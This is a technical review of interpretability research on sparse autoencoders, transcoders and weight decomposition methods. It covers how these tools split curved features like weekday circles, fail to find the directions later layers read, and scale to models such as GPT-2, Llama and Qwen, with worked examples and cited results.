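With four latents, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, exactly reconstructing the point at 20 degrees requires strengths of 0.94 and 0.34, which sum to 1.28. With 24 latents, it requires strengths of 0.67 and 0.34 from the neighbours at 15 and 30 degrees, which sum to 1.01, close to the smallest possible sum of 1.

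So the loss keeps falling as more latents each cover a shorter arc of the circle, whichever way the SAE enforces sparsity. The extra latents represent nothing new, because 24 latents describe the same circle as four. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) saw this pattern in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (a manifold here is a curved shape with few dimensions). They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle, using 4, 8 and 24 latents, and the loss kept improving slightly for dozens of latents.

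### When finer arcs crowd out rare features

A fixed-width SAE has to divide its latents between shorter arcs and features it hasn't learned yet. Suppose the circle is present on 1% of inputs and the SAE uses one active latent for it. Going from 8 to 16 latents lowers the squared error on those inputs from 0.050 to 0.013. That is a reduction of 0.0046 per added latent, or 0.000046 averaged over all inputs. Learning a separate feature of strength 1 lowers the average error by that feature's firing rate. The eight added latents therefore reduce error more by shortening the arcs, unless some unlearned features are present on more than about one input in 22,000.

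Michaud and colleagues turn this trade-off into a model of how SAEs scale. The total loss is

Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the firing rate of feature i and L(nᵢ) is the loss on inputs with that feature when it has nᵢ latents. If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and N latents go to the N most frequent features. If features are curved, L falls gradually. The model assumes that the firing rate of the feature with rank i is proportional to i^−(1+α) and that L(n) is proportional to n^−β. When β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its width. When β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide would discover only five times as many features.

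A single curved feature can cause this. In one simulation, only the most frequent feature was curved, its β was far below α, and an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

For the circle with one active latent, doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, so β is 2 and a circle alone is harmless. Surfaces with more dimensions take many more patches to cover. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on spheres of six to eight dimensions.

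They leave open whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime. They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from Gemma Scope latents, whose firing rates fall with rank as a power law with exponents between −0.57 and −0.74. But in their model the exponent is −(1+α), so those exponents would make α negative, and the harmful regime would not arise. They also warn that absorption and the arcs distort the firing rates, so the estimate is weak evidence either way.

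Their best evidence against the danger comes from features whose strength varies. When they drew points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, instead of always 1, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. This is probably because a ReLU or JumpReLU latent can't keep to a short arc when the distance varies. To fire only within 15 degrees of its direction at a distance of 1, it needs a threshold of 0.97. With that threshold, it would never fire at a distance of 0.5, and at a distance of 2 it would fire within 61 degrees.

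Strength does vary for the weekdays, as the cone shows, but Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on these shapes. A TopK SAE keeps only its largest latents, and if its encoder has no bias terms, lengthening the activation doesn't change which latents those are. It could keep dividing the circle into arcs at every strength, so the reassuring result may not apply to it.

### Forty-eight known shapes

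*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which an SAE can represent a curved feature. In capture, the same small group of latents is active at every point on the shape and spans the space that contains it. In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the shape and rarely fire together. In dilution, many overlapping latents fire at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

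To see when each occurs, they built artificial activations from 48 shapes with known positions in 128 dimensions: six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, with almost no noise. They rescaled the shapes to the same typical size so that none dominated the loss. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and values of k from 3 to 25, and measured how well a few latents could reconstruct each shape's contribution.

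The SAE captured the shapes best near k = 4. With fewer active latents it shattered them, and with many more it diluted them. The best k equals the number of shapes present, but each shape occupies between one and four dimensions, about 2.6 on average, so describing four of them fully would take about ten active latents. The best k in this experiment is therefore a compromise and doesn't show that the SAE recovered the shapes completely.

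Their standard for capture is also slightly too strict for an ordinary SAE. It allows no more latents than the shape has dimensions, which is two for a circle. But latent strengths can't be negative, so two latents can reach only the wedge between their directions. Covering a circle centred on zero takes at least three latents, with two active at a time.

That correction is too small to explain results from a language model. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on features such as colour, temperature, age and year. Reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more latents per feature, until the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the feature occupies. They conclude that current SAEs dilute these features.

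The latents for years show that this kind of division can still be a reasonable way to encode a number. Most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit of a year and others that responded to the decade. Ten latents for the last digit and 20 for the decade could identify 200 years, which would take 200 latents if each year had its own, but no single latent in this code represents a year.

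### The geometry that each type of SAE assumes

The type of SAE affects how it divides a shape among its latents, because the encoder determines where in activation space each latent can fire. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out these regions for three types of SAE.

| Type | Where a latent fires | What this assumes about a concept |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates it from all others |
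| TopK | In wedges that start at the centre | Its angle separates it from all others, and every concept needs the same number of latents |

A flat boundary can't isolate a concept that others surround. If one group of activations lies at the centre of a ring of other groups, any straight line with the centre on one side also has part of the ring on that side. The same problem arises when concepts differ only in strength. If one concept has strength 1 and another has strength 10 along the same direction, a ReLU latent that fires for the first also fires for the second. TopK has trouble with both cases because the concepts don't differ in angle.

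Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) report in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a summary of the work, that the predicted failures occurred. On artificial clusters in a plane, ReLU and JumpReLU latents had low F1 scores for a cluster that no straight line separates from the rest. When clusters had different numbers of dimensions, TopK had large errors on those with more than k dimensions. Similar problems appeared with a small transformer trained on formal languages and with the image model DINOv2.

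Both artificial tests probably exaggerate the problem for language models. In a plane, a cluster is easily surrounded by others so that no flat boundary can isolate it, but with thousands of dimensions there are many more directions in which one could. Also, when each input belongs to one cluster, a fixed k gives every concept the same number of latents. In a language model, many features share the k active latents on each token, so a two-dimensional feature can use two of them and another feature can use one.

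Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE. Each latent responds to how close the activation is to a learned point, and the latents' strengths always sum to 1. SpaDE can therefore isolate a surrounded cluster and vary the number of active latents. In their tests, it did better than the other types. But on Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the five standard types.

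An SAE that suits single clusters may be a poor choice when several features are present in superposition. Suppose an activation is the sum of a point for the day and a point for the month. A learned point close to such an activation represents only one combination of day and month, so covering them all takes 7 × 12 = 84 points. Directions can be added together, so 7 + 12 = 19 are enough.

### Variation spread over many dimensions

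Curved features with two or three dimensions still leave a trace in the dictionary. An activity such as reasoning, which can take countless forms, might leave almost none. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, model the activation for a piece of reasoning as

h = a v + b g

where v is the direction of a cue that often accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait", and g is Gaussian variation spread evenly over many other directions. The variation stands for the different ways of phrasing the reasoning and dividing it into steps. The dictionary contains v and a full set of perpendicular directions for g, so without a penalty the reconstruction would be exact.

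An L1 penalty of weight λ lowers every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero. Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8. About 72% of the variation's squared size survives if it has one dimension, 32% if it has ten, and 1% if it has 100. The total variation is the same in each case, but spreading it over more dimensions leaves less in each, so the penalty removes more of it. Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving part shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, and prove a similar result for TopK.

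The argument depends on the variation being Gaussian, so that no direction in it is sparser than any other. If reasoning instead consisted of recurring steps, such as checking a sign or trying a smaller case, a wide enough dictionary could have a latent for each step. Ma and colleagues describe the model as a motivation for their experiments, and it shouldn't be treated as more than that.

The experiments tested the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text, by inserting a few of the words that most strongly activated each latent into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45 to 90% of the latents. For the rest, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. No latent met all the criteria for a reasoning feature.

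The criteria are strict, and each latent was classified by the most effective of several ways of inserting words, which raises the share that fails. Choosing latents by their difference in activity also favours those that detect cues. The results are good evidence against identifying reasoning features in this way, but they don't show that the SAE discarded the reasoning, which could be spread over latents that each differ only a little in activity between the two kinds of text.

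### Grouping the latents after training

Defenders of SAEs can reply that dividing a shape among latents loses nothing, because an SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their geometry. A researcher then only has to find the latents that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues make this case and use it to explain why SAEs trained on the same activations can disagree. They found little agreement when they compared SAEs of different types latent by latent, but close agreement when they compared only the codes for points on one shape.

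Finding the groups is harder than it was for the weekdays. Engels and colleagues relied on similar directions, but latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and a group that captures a shape may consist of perpendicular ones. Bhalla and colleagues instead used a model from physics, the Ising model, which describes which latents are active together:

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

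Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if not, hᵢ accounts for how often the latent fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents. Latents that jointly capture a shape have positive links, while latents that cover different arcs have negative links because they exclude one another. Both kinds of link count as evidence of a group.

On the 48 artificial shapes, the links separated the groups cleanly when k was between about 8 and 16. At lower k, several shapes shared the same latents, and at higher k, single shapes split into several groups. In Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

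The comparison between ways of grouping latents covered only three features, with three latents each that Bhalla and colleagues had chosen using labels. Links between latents matched these groups well, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent fires when another does, but similarity of directions did not.

Rare features are likely to cause more trouble. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 1% of inputs fire together on one input in 10,000, so a million inputs are enough to notice if they never do. If each fires on one input in 10,000, unrelated latents would fire together only once in 100 million inputs, so never seeing them together in a million inputs is almost no evidence that they are related. Someone must also work out what each group means. In GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups by how irreducible they looked, and Engels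 and colleagues were unsure why they had not found more interpretable groups.

Grouping latents has worked best where a researcher could recognise the shape and test it, as with the weekday plane from Mistral's SAE. Bhalla and colleagues call their own method a workaround, because some latents respond to parts of several features and blur the groups. Grouping also can't recover a rare feature that has no latent because the SAE used its latents to split a common feature into shorter arcs.

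## Squaring a number: features defined by what later layers read

The weekday circle is visible in the activations once a researcher has isolated the right tokens. Other features can't be found this way, because only the next layer's weights distinguish them from other directions. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used such cases to argue against studying one layer's activations in isolation, as PCA and SAEs do. They said this approach will probably find features that describe the statistical structure of the activations, and these may not be the features the model uses.

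### Ten neurons and one direction

One of their examples is a layer of ten neurons that together compute the square of a number x. In a simple version, x is between −5 and 5. Five neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and so on up to ReLU(x − 4), and the other five compute the same functions of −x. The next layer takes a weighted sum of the ten values, with a weight of 1 for ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and a weight of 2 for the rest. When x is 3, the activations are (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The sum equals x² at every whole number and is at most 0.25 too large in between.

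In this layer, the feature x² is the direction that the ten weights define, and the next layer ignores any change perpendicular to it. Different weights would read a different feature from the same neurons:

| Weights on the first five neurons | Weights on the other five | What the next layer reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | The square of x |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | The absolute value of x |
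| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | x itself |

The activations are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which feature the network uses. The five thresholds might be a hint, because a trained network that needed only the absolute value of x wouldn't need that many. But this would help only someone who already suspected that the layer approximates a curve.

If x is uniformly distributed over its range, PC1 explains 72% of the variance and is perpendicular to the direction the next layer reads. PC2 explains 25% and lies 37 degrees from that direction. An SAE would probably miss that direction too, because the activations trace a bent curve through the ten dimensions as x changes, and the SAE would cover the curve with short arcs, as it does with a circle.

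A language model would compute many functions with the same neurons. The Apollo researchers imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions of rarely active numbers, with ten neurons for each function, so each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average. The activity for one function fills up to ten dimensions, but the next layer reads only one of them, and the rest are by-products. A latent along a by-product dimension would still fire on the right inputs, so it could have a sensible description.

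### Red squares, or red and square

Another example concerns what counts as one feature. Suppose a layer represents one coloured shape at a time, either red or blue and either a square or a circle, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Two dictionaries of four latents reconstruct the activations exactly. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have strength 1, they compare as follows:

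| Dictionary | Latents | Active on a red square | L0 | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Red, blue, square, circle | Red and square | 2 | 2 |
| Combined | Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | Red square | 1 | 1.41 |

The combined dictionary is better on both measures of sparsity, so an SAE will learn it at any penalty weight, even though no later layer reads "red square".

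The example depends on every input having exactly one colour and one shape. In the earlier two-dimensional example, features A and B rarely occurred together, so a combined latent brought almost no gain. The result also depends on dictionary width, since ten colours and ten shapes take 20 separate latents but 100 combined ones. The Apollo researchers accept that an SAE could learn the separate dictionary if three colours and three shapes are present at once, because a one-step encoder would then activate all nine combined latents, compared with six separate ones. But they point out that this dictionary might also be wrong, because later layers might read "red square" as a unit even where separate latents are sparser.

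Different later computations could read the same activations in different ways. For example, a model might represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Some computations might read "elephant" to recall facts about elephants, while others read "size", which also applies to houses. An elephant's activation can then be described either as "elephant" with strength 1 or as a combination of 50 attributes. A dictionary can use either description, but using both at full strength would make the reconstruction twice as long as the activation. If it used each at half strength, a computation that reads only "elephant" would seem to depend half on the elephant latent and half on the 50 attributes.

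Critics of this example replied that an elephant defined entirely by its attributes is only a frequent combination of them, so the attributes are the real units. The dictionary of attributes would then be correct, but the computations that recall facts about elephants would look needlessly complicated when described in terms of attributes, as they would when described in terms of neurons. Later computations read both "elephant" and "size", so both count as used features, but no single dictionary gives the strengths of both.

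### Replies to the argument

Several interpretability researchers defended studying activations. One argued that a layer's activations contain all the information the rest of the model uses, so they are a good place to start. The Apollo researchers answered that this is equally true of the raw neurons, which represent the activations without error, so the difficulty is in finding the right directions.

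Another reply was that combined features can still be informative. Someone who finds the latents "red square" and "red circle" has learned that the model represents red, and can add up the effects of the two latents to estimate the effect of red on later layers. The Apollo researchers objected that this uses the model's later computations to reassemble its features, which the dictionary should have done. The defender answered that knowing which concepts a model represents, without their exact structure, would already be a great advance. This defence is strong for someone looking for unknown concepts, since "red square" is a good clue to both red and square, but weaker for someone who wants to change only the model's use of red.

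The most practical reply was that interventions can test a candidate direction. The Apollo researchers agreed that interventions give some evidence, but asked how to distinguish a direction the network uses from one that points roughly the same way. In the squaring example, pushing the activations along PC2 changes the next layer's sum 80% as much as an equal push along the direction the network reads, so PC2 would seem to pass the test.

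The Apollo researchers acknowledged that their argument doesn't prove that studying activations must fail. The examples show that activations don't always determine which features a network uses, but not how often this happens in language models. One critic thought that existing SAEs didn't seem to contain many by-products like those in the squaring example, though this was also an impression, not a measurement.

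### Recovered directions whose latents never fire

Interventions can also expose errors when the true directions are known. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 rarely active features into eight dimensions and then rebuild them. The network represented 22 of the features and dropped the rest. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the eight-dimensional activations and paired each feature with the latent whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to the feature's direction. For each pair, Bal presented the feature alone, ablated the latent and measured the change in the network's output.

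In the better SAE, which had a k of 4, each of the 22 features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. For 20 of them, the latent fired when the feature was present. For the other two, the similarity was above 0.999 but the latent never fired. Ablating a latent that fired typically changed its feature's output about 134 times as much as it changed the other outputs.

The cause was that pairs of features shared one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The SAE had learned one latent for each pair, and because a latent's activation can't be negative, it fired for only one of the two features. The other feature had a cosine similarity of nearly −1 with the latent, which counted as a near-perfect match only because Bal ignored the sign. A signed score would have revealed both errors.

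The summary of Bal's paper gives a much higher figure, that up to 77% of recovered features in a poor SAE had no causal effect. This comes from an earlier run with a k of 13, in which the latents for 17 of the 22 features never fired. Only one of those 17 had a similarity above 0.9, so the other 16 had not passed the test for recovery. When Bal repeated the experiment with a stricter procedure for reproducing results, 18 features passed in the poor SAE. Three of those, again members of opposite pairs, had a latent that never fired.

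Bal also set these latents to negative strengths, which restored the missing features with little effect on the others. This confirms that the directions are right, but the SAE can never produce a negative strength itself, so a monitor that relied on these latents would still miss the features.

A test on GPT-2 Small was much less conclusive. Bal wrote example sentences for 83 concepts, estimated a direction for each, and lowered the similarity required for a match to 0.5. Seven of the concepts had a matching latent in a published SAE, and one of those latents never fired on its concept. One latent was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal leaves open whether that latent responds to several things or whether the estimated directions share something unrelated to the concepts.

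### Training on the model's predictions

Interventions test latents after training. An end-to-end SAE instead builds the model's use of the activations into the training objective. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction error with

KL(ŷ, y) + φ × (sum of strengths)

Here y is the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, and ŷ is its predictions when the SAE's output replaces the activation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The model's weights stay fixed. Leaving out a direction doesn't increase the KL if the direction has no effect on the model's predictions, however much variance it holds.

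For the ten neurons that compute a square, this objective can find the right direction. A latent at an angle θ to the direction that the next layer reads needs a strength proportional to x²/cos θ to produce the right sum, so the L1 penalty is smallest when θ is zero. A limit on the number of active latents wouldn't have this effect, because a single latent works at any angle below 90 degrees. Even with the L1 penalty, the objective doesn't solve the problem of coloured shapes, because both dictionaries lead to the same predictions and the combined one is still sparser. End-to-end SAEs keep the assumption that few latents are active on each input, and change only the measure of what the SAE must preserve.

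Braun and colleagues worried that an SAE might produce the right predictions by a route that the model doesn't normally use. They therefore trained a further version that also had to reproduce the activations in all later layers. They compared three SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, each with 46,080 latents, choosing penalty weights that gave a similar increase in the model's loss:

| What the SAE had to preserve | L0 | Latents that ever activated | Increase in the model's loss |
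|---|---|---|---|
| Activations in its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed more than twice as many active latents as the one trained on predictions alone. Training the ordinary SAE on twice as much data or widening its dictionary didn't noticeably narrow the gap. Its dictionary also had more latents pointing in similar directions, which suggests that some of them represented distinctions with little effect on the model's predictions. The end-to-end versions, however, took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

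The SAE trained on predictions alone did change how later layers reached those predictions. It left much larger errors in their activations than the ordinary SAE did, and its latents weren't consistent between training runs. The version that was also trained to match later activations had errors there close to the ordinary SAE's, and its latents were at least as easy for language models to describe. But the added term is a squared error, so variance matters again, this time in later layers. The experiment also predates TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and both end-to-end versions were trained on the same quantity used to measure success.

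### Layer outputs and gradients

Like an SAE, a transcoder has a wide list of latents with few active on each token, but researchers train it to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, which adds information about that layer's computation. The study of the rhyming couplet used a method from this family. A transcoder trained on the squaring layer would have to write x² along the direction that carries it in the layer's output, so the nine by-products would disappear. But it would probably need several ReLU latents active at once to approximate the curve, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

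A transcoder can still learn features that belong only to the data. If a layer rotates activations that lie on a curve, a transcoder would still divide the curve into many latents, although the layer does the same calculation for every point. The Apollo researchers accepted this objection and said they doubted that existing end-to-end SAEs or transcoders could handle all of their examples.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compared transcoders trained on each layer's output with transcoders trained end to end on the whole model's predictions. Transcoders did well on the objective used to train them but much less consistently on other objectives, and training on predictions seems to have made the latents less coherent. These mixed results are less encouraging than the 2024 comparison, although they concern transcoders and a different model.

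Gradients give more direct information about use. For the squaring layer, the gradient of a squared error with respect to the ten activations is

(sum − x²) × (the ten weights)

Every gradient is a multiple of the direction that the next layer reads, so PCA on the gradients finds that direction. This needs no assumption about sparsity, but PCA can still find at most one direction per dimension. A language model's gradients also point in many directions, because its loss depends on many computations at once. Researchers have proposed combining gradients with dictionary learning, so that sparsity applies to each latent's estimated effect on the output. Some who tried a similar penalty in another setting found training difficult and very sensitive to hyperparameters.

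### Splitting the weights

The direction that the next layer reads is part of that layer's weights, so the Apollo researchers also proposed decomposing the weights themselves. The first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists its three requirements: the components must add up to the model's original weights, the model must need as few of them as possible on any input, and each must be simple.

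The newest version from this line of work is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues developed at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices plus a small remainder:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each component measures how far its input lies along v and writes a proportional amount along u. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition. In the squaring example, the next layer's weights form a matrix with a single row, so the matrix is already one component that reads the right direction.

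Training then works as follows:

1. A separate network estimates how necessary each component is on each token, as a number g between 0 and 1.
2. The method multiplies each component by a factor between g and 1. A component with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish.
3. It compares the predictions of the altered model with those of the original. It draws some of the factors at random and searches for others that do the most damage.
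4. A penalty keeps the values of g low, and another discourages components that are needed on many tokens.

VPD moves the sparsity assumption from the activations to the weights. It assumes that the model needs few parts of its weights on each token. Bushnaq and colleagues take this for granted, because otherwise nobody could split a network into parts with separate functions. A feature's variance no longer matters in itself, because VPD mainly tests effects on predictions.

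It is important that unneeded components can be removed in any combination. Otherwise, the method could learn a separate component for each training example, which produced the right output on that example and stayed off on all others. When the search can switch such components back on, they ruin the output on one another's examples. This freedom also keeps the method from counting two components as unnecessary because they cancel each other, as the latents that rebuilt GPT-2's massive activations did.

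The same rule limits combined features. Suppose a matrix has to pass on colour and shape, and each colour and each shape has its own direction. Then, as vectors,

red square + blue circle = red circle + blue square

A component reads the activation linearly, with no threshold. If it reads zero from red circles, blue squares and blue circles, it must also read zero from red squares. So, unlike an SAE latent, a component cannot respond only to red squares.

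With few colours and shapes, the sparsity penalty can still favour the wrong components. Three components that respond to red squares, red circles and blue squares can together represent blue circles. This takes an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5 components per input, compared with 2 for separate colours and shapes, so the penalty is lower. With ten colours and ten shapes, the same construction takes 2.62 components on average, so the penalty favours separate colours and shapes, which still take 2.

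### A whole language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, decomposing all 24 of its weight matrices other than the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 components remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them on each token. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many components, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents, which suggests that they kept splitting features into finer ones.

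Even when use is sparse overall, some components can be needed on almost every token. Two components in the second layer, which together make the model attend to recent tokens, were necessary on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. The penalty is larger for such components, but the model's predictions are worse without them, so VPD keeps them.

The reconstruction is only approximate. With every component switched on, the model predicted text as well as it had after 82% of its original training compute. With only the necessary components on, the figure fell to between 8 and 12%. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE's reconstruction gave a similar result, but Bushnaq and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison because the models are so different.

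A more basic weakness is that some combinations of supposedly unnecessary components matter a great deal. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, since an extensive search can add up many tiny interferences that never combine in practice. They acknowledge that they don't know how much robustness is enough.

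Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a component that the model needed when predicting emoticons and added the output direction for the letter "o" to what the component writes. The model then became more likely to predict "o" at those points, which shows that changing the component changes the output in the expected way. However, they chose the case because it looked easy, and standard fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

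### Larger models

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced this by looking only for the components the model needs for chosen inputs and leaving everything else to a single large component. They extracted the parts of a four-layer model that handle CSS, the language of web page styles, with about 7% of the compute used for the model's full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other text.

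Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested the approach from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on larger models and found that it was not ready for use at scale, although its developers had called it "more-or-less ready" in an announcement. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models, then gave a language model four texts on which a component fired and one that belonged to a different component. The score is how often the language model picked out the text from the different component, and guessing gives 0.20.

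| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, also trained on the matrix's output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Transcoder, treated as a weight decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD, their own method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

VPD's components were close to meaningless in the two larger models. Cao and colleagues attribute this to VPD learning from the model's final predictions, since the training signal has to pass back through every later layer. But adding a local signal helped VPD only a little, so this can't be the whole explanation. The VPD results also come from a rival group that trained it on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the matrices of their model together.

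Activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) links each weight component to one latent of an SAE-like encoder. The encoder reads the model's activations and selects a few latents for each token with BatchTopK, and a component is used only when its latent is active. ASPD trains the latents to reconstruct the activations and the selected components to reproduce the weight matrix's output. On Qwen-3-8B, the largest model to which these studies have applied parameter decomposition, removing the components linked to a feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. But the absolute effect was modest, since the edits still changed other features substantially.

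Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 components and looked for the name-completion circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had described. ASPD found components for several of the circuit's known steps without any labels. One pair of components belonged to a head that helps steer attention away from the repeated name. When they deleted this pair from the weights, the head's attention to that name fell sharply, which is good evidence that GPT-2 uses the pair.

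ASPD doesn't require the components to add up to the original weights, or the unneeded ones to be removable in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that these requirements had mixed or harmful effects. It again assumes that few latents are active on each token, and its two squared errors again favour directions with high variance. It has therefore scaled to larger models partly by returning to the assumptions that the Apollo researchers criticised. If a layer held one coloured shape at a time, training would again push ASPD's encoder to learn "red square".
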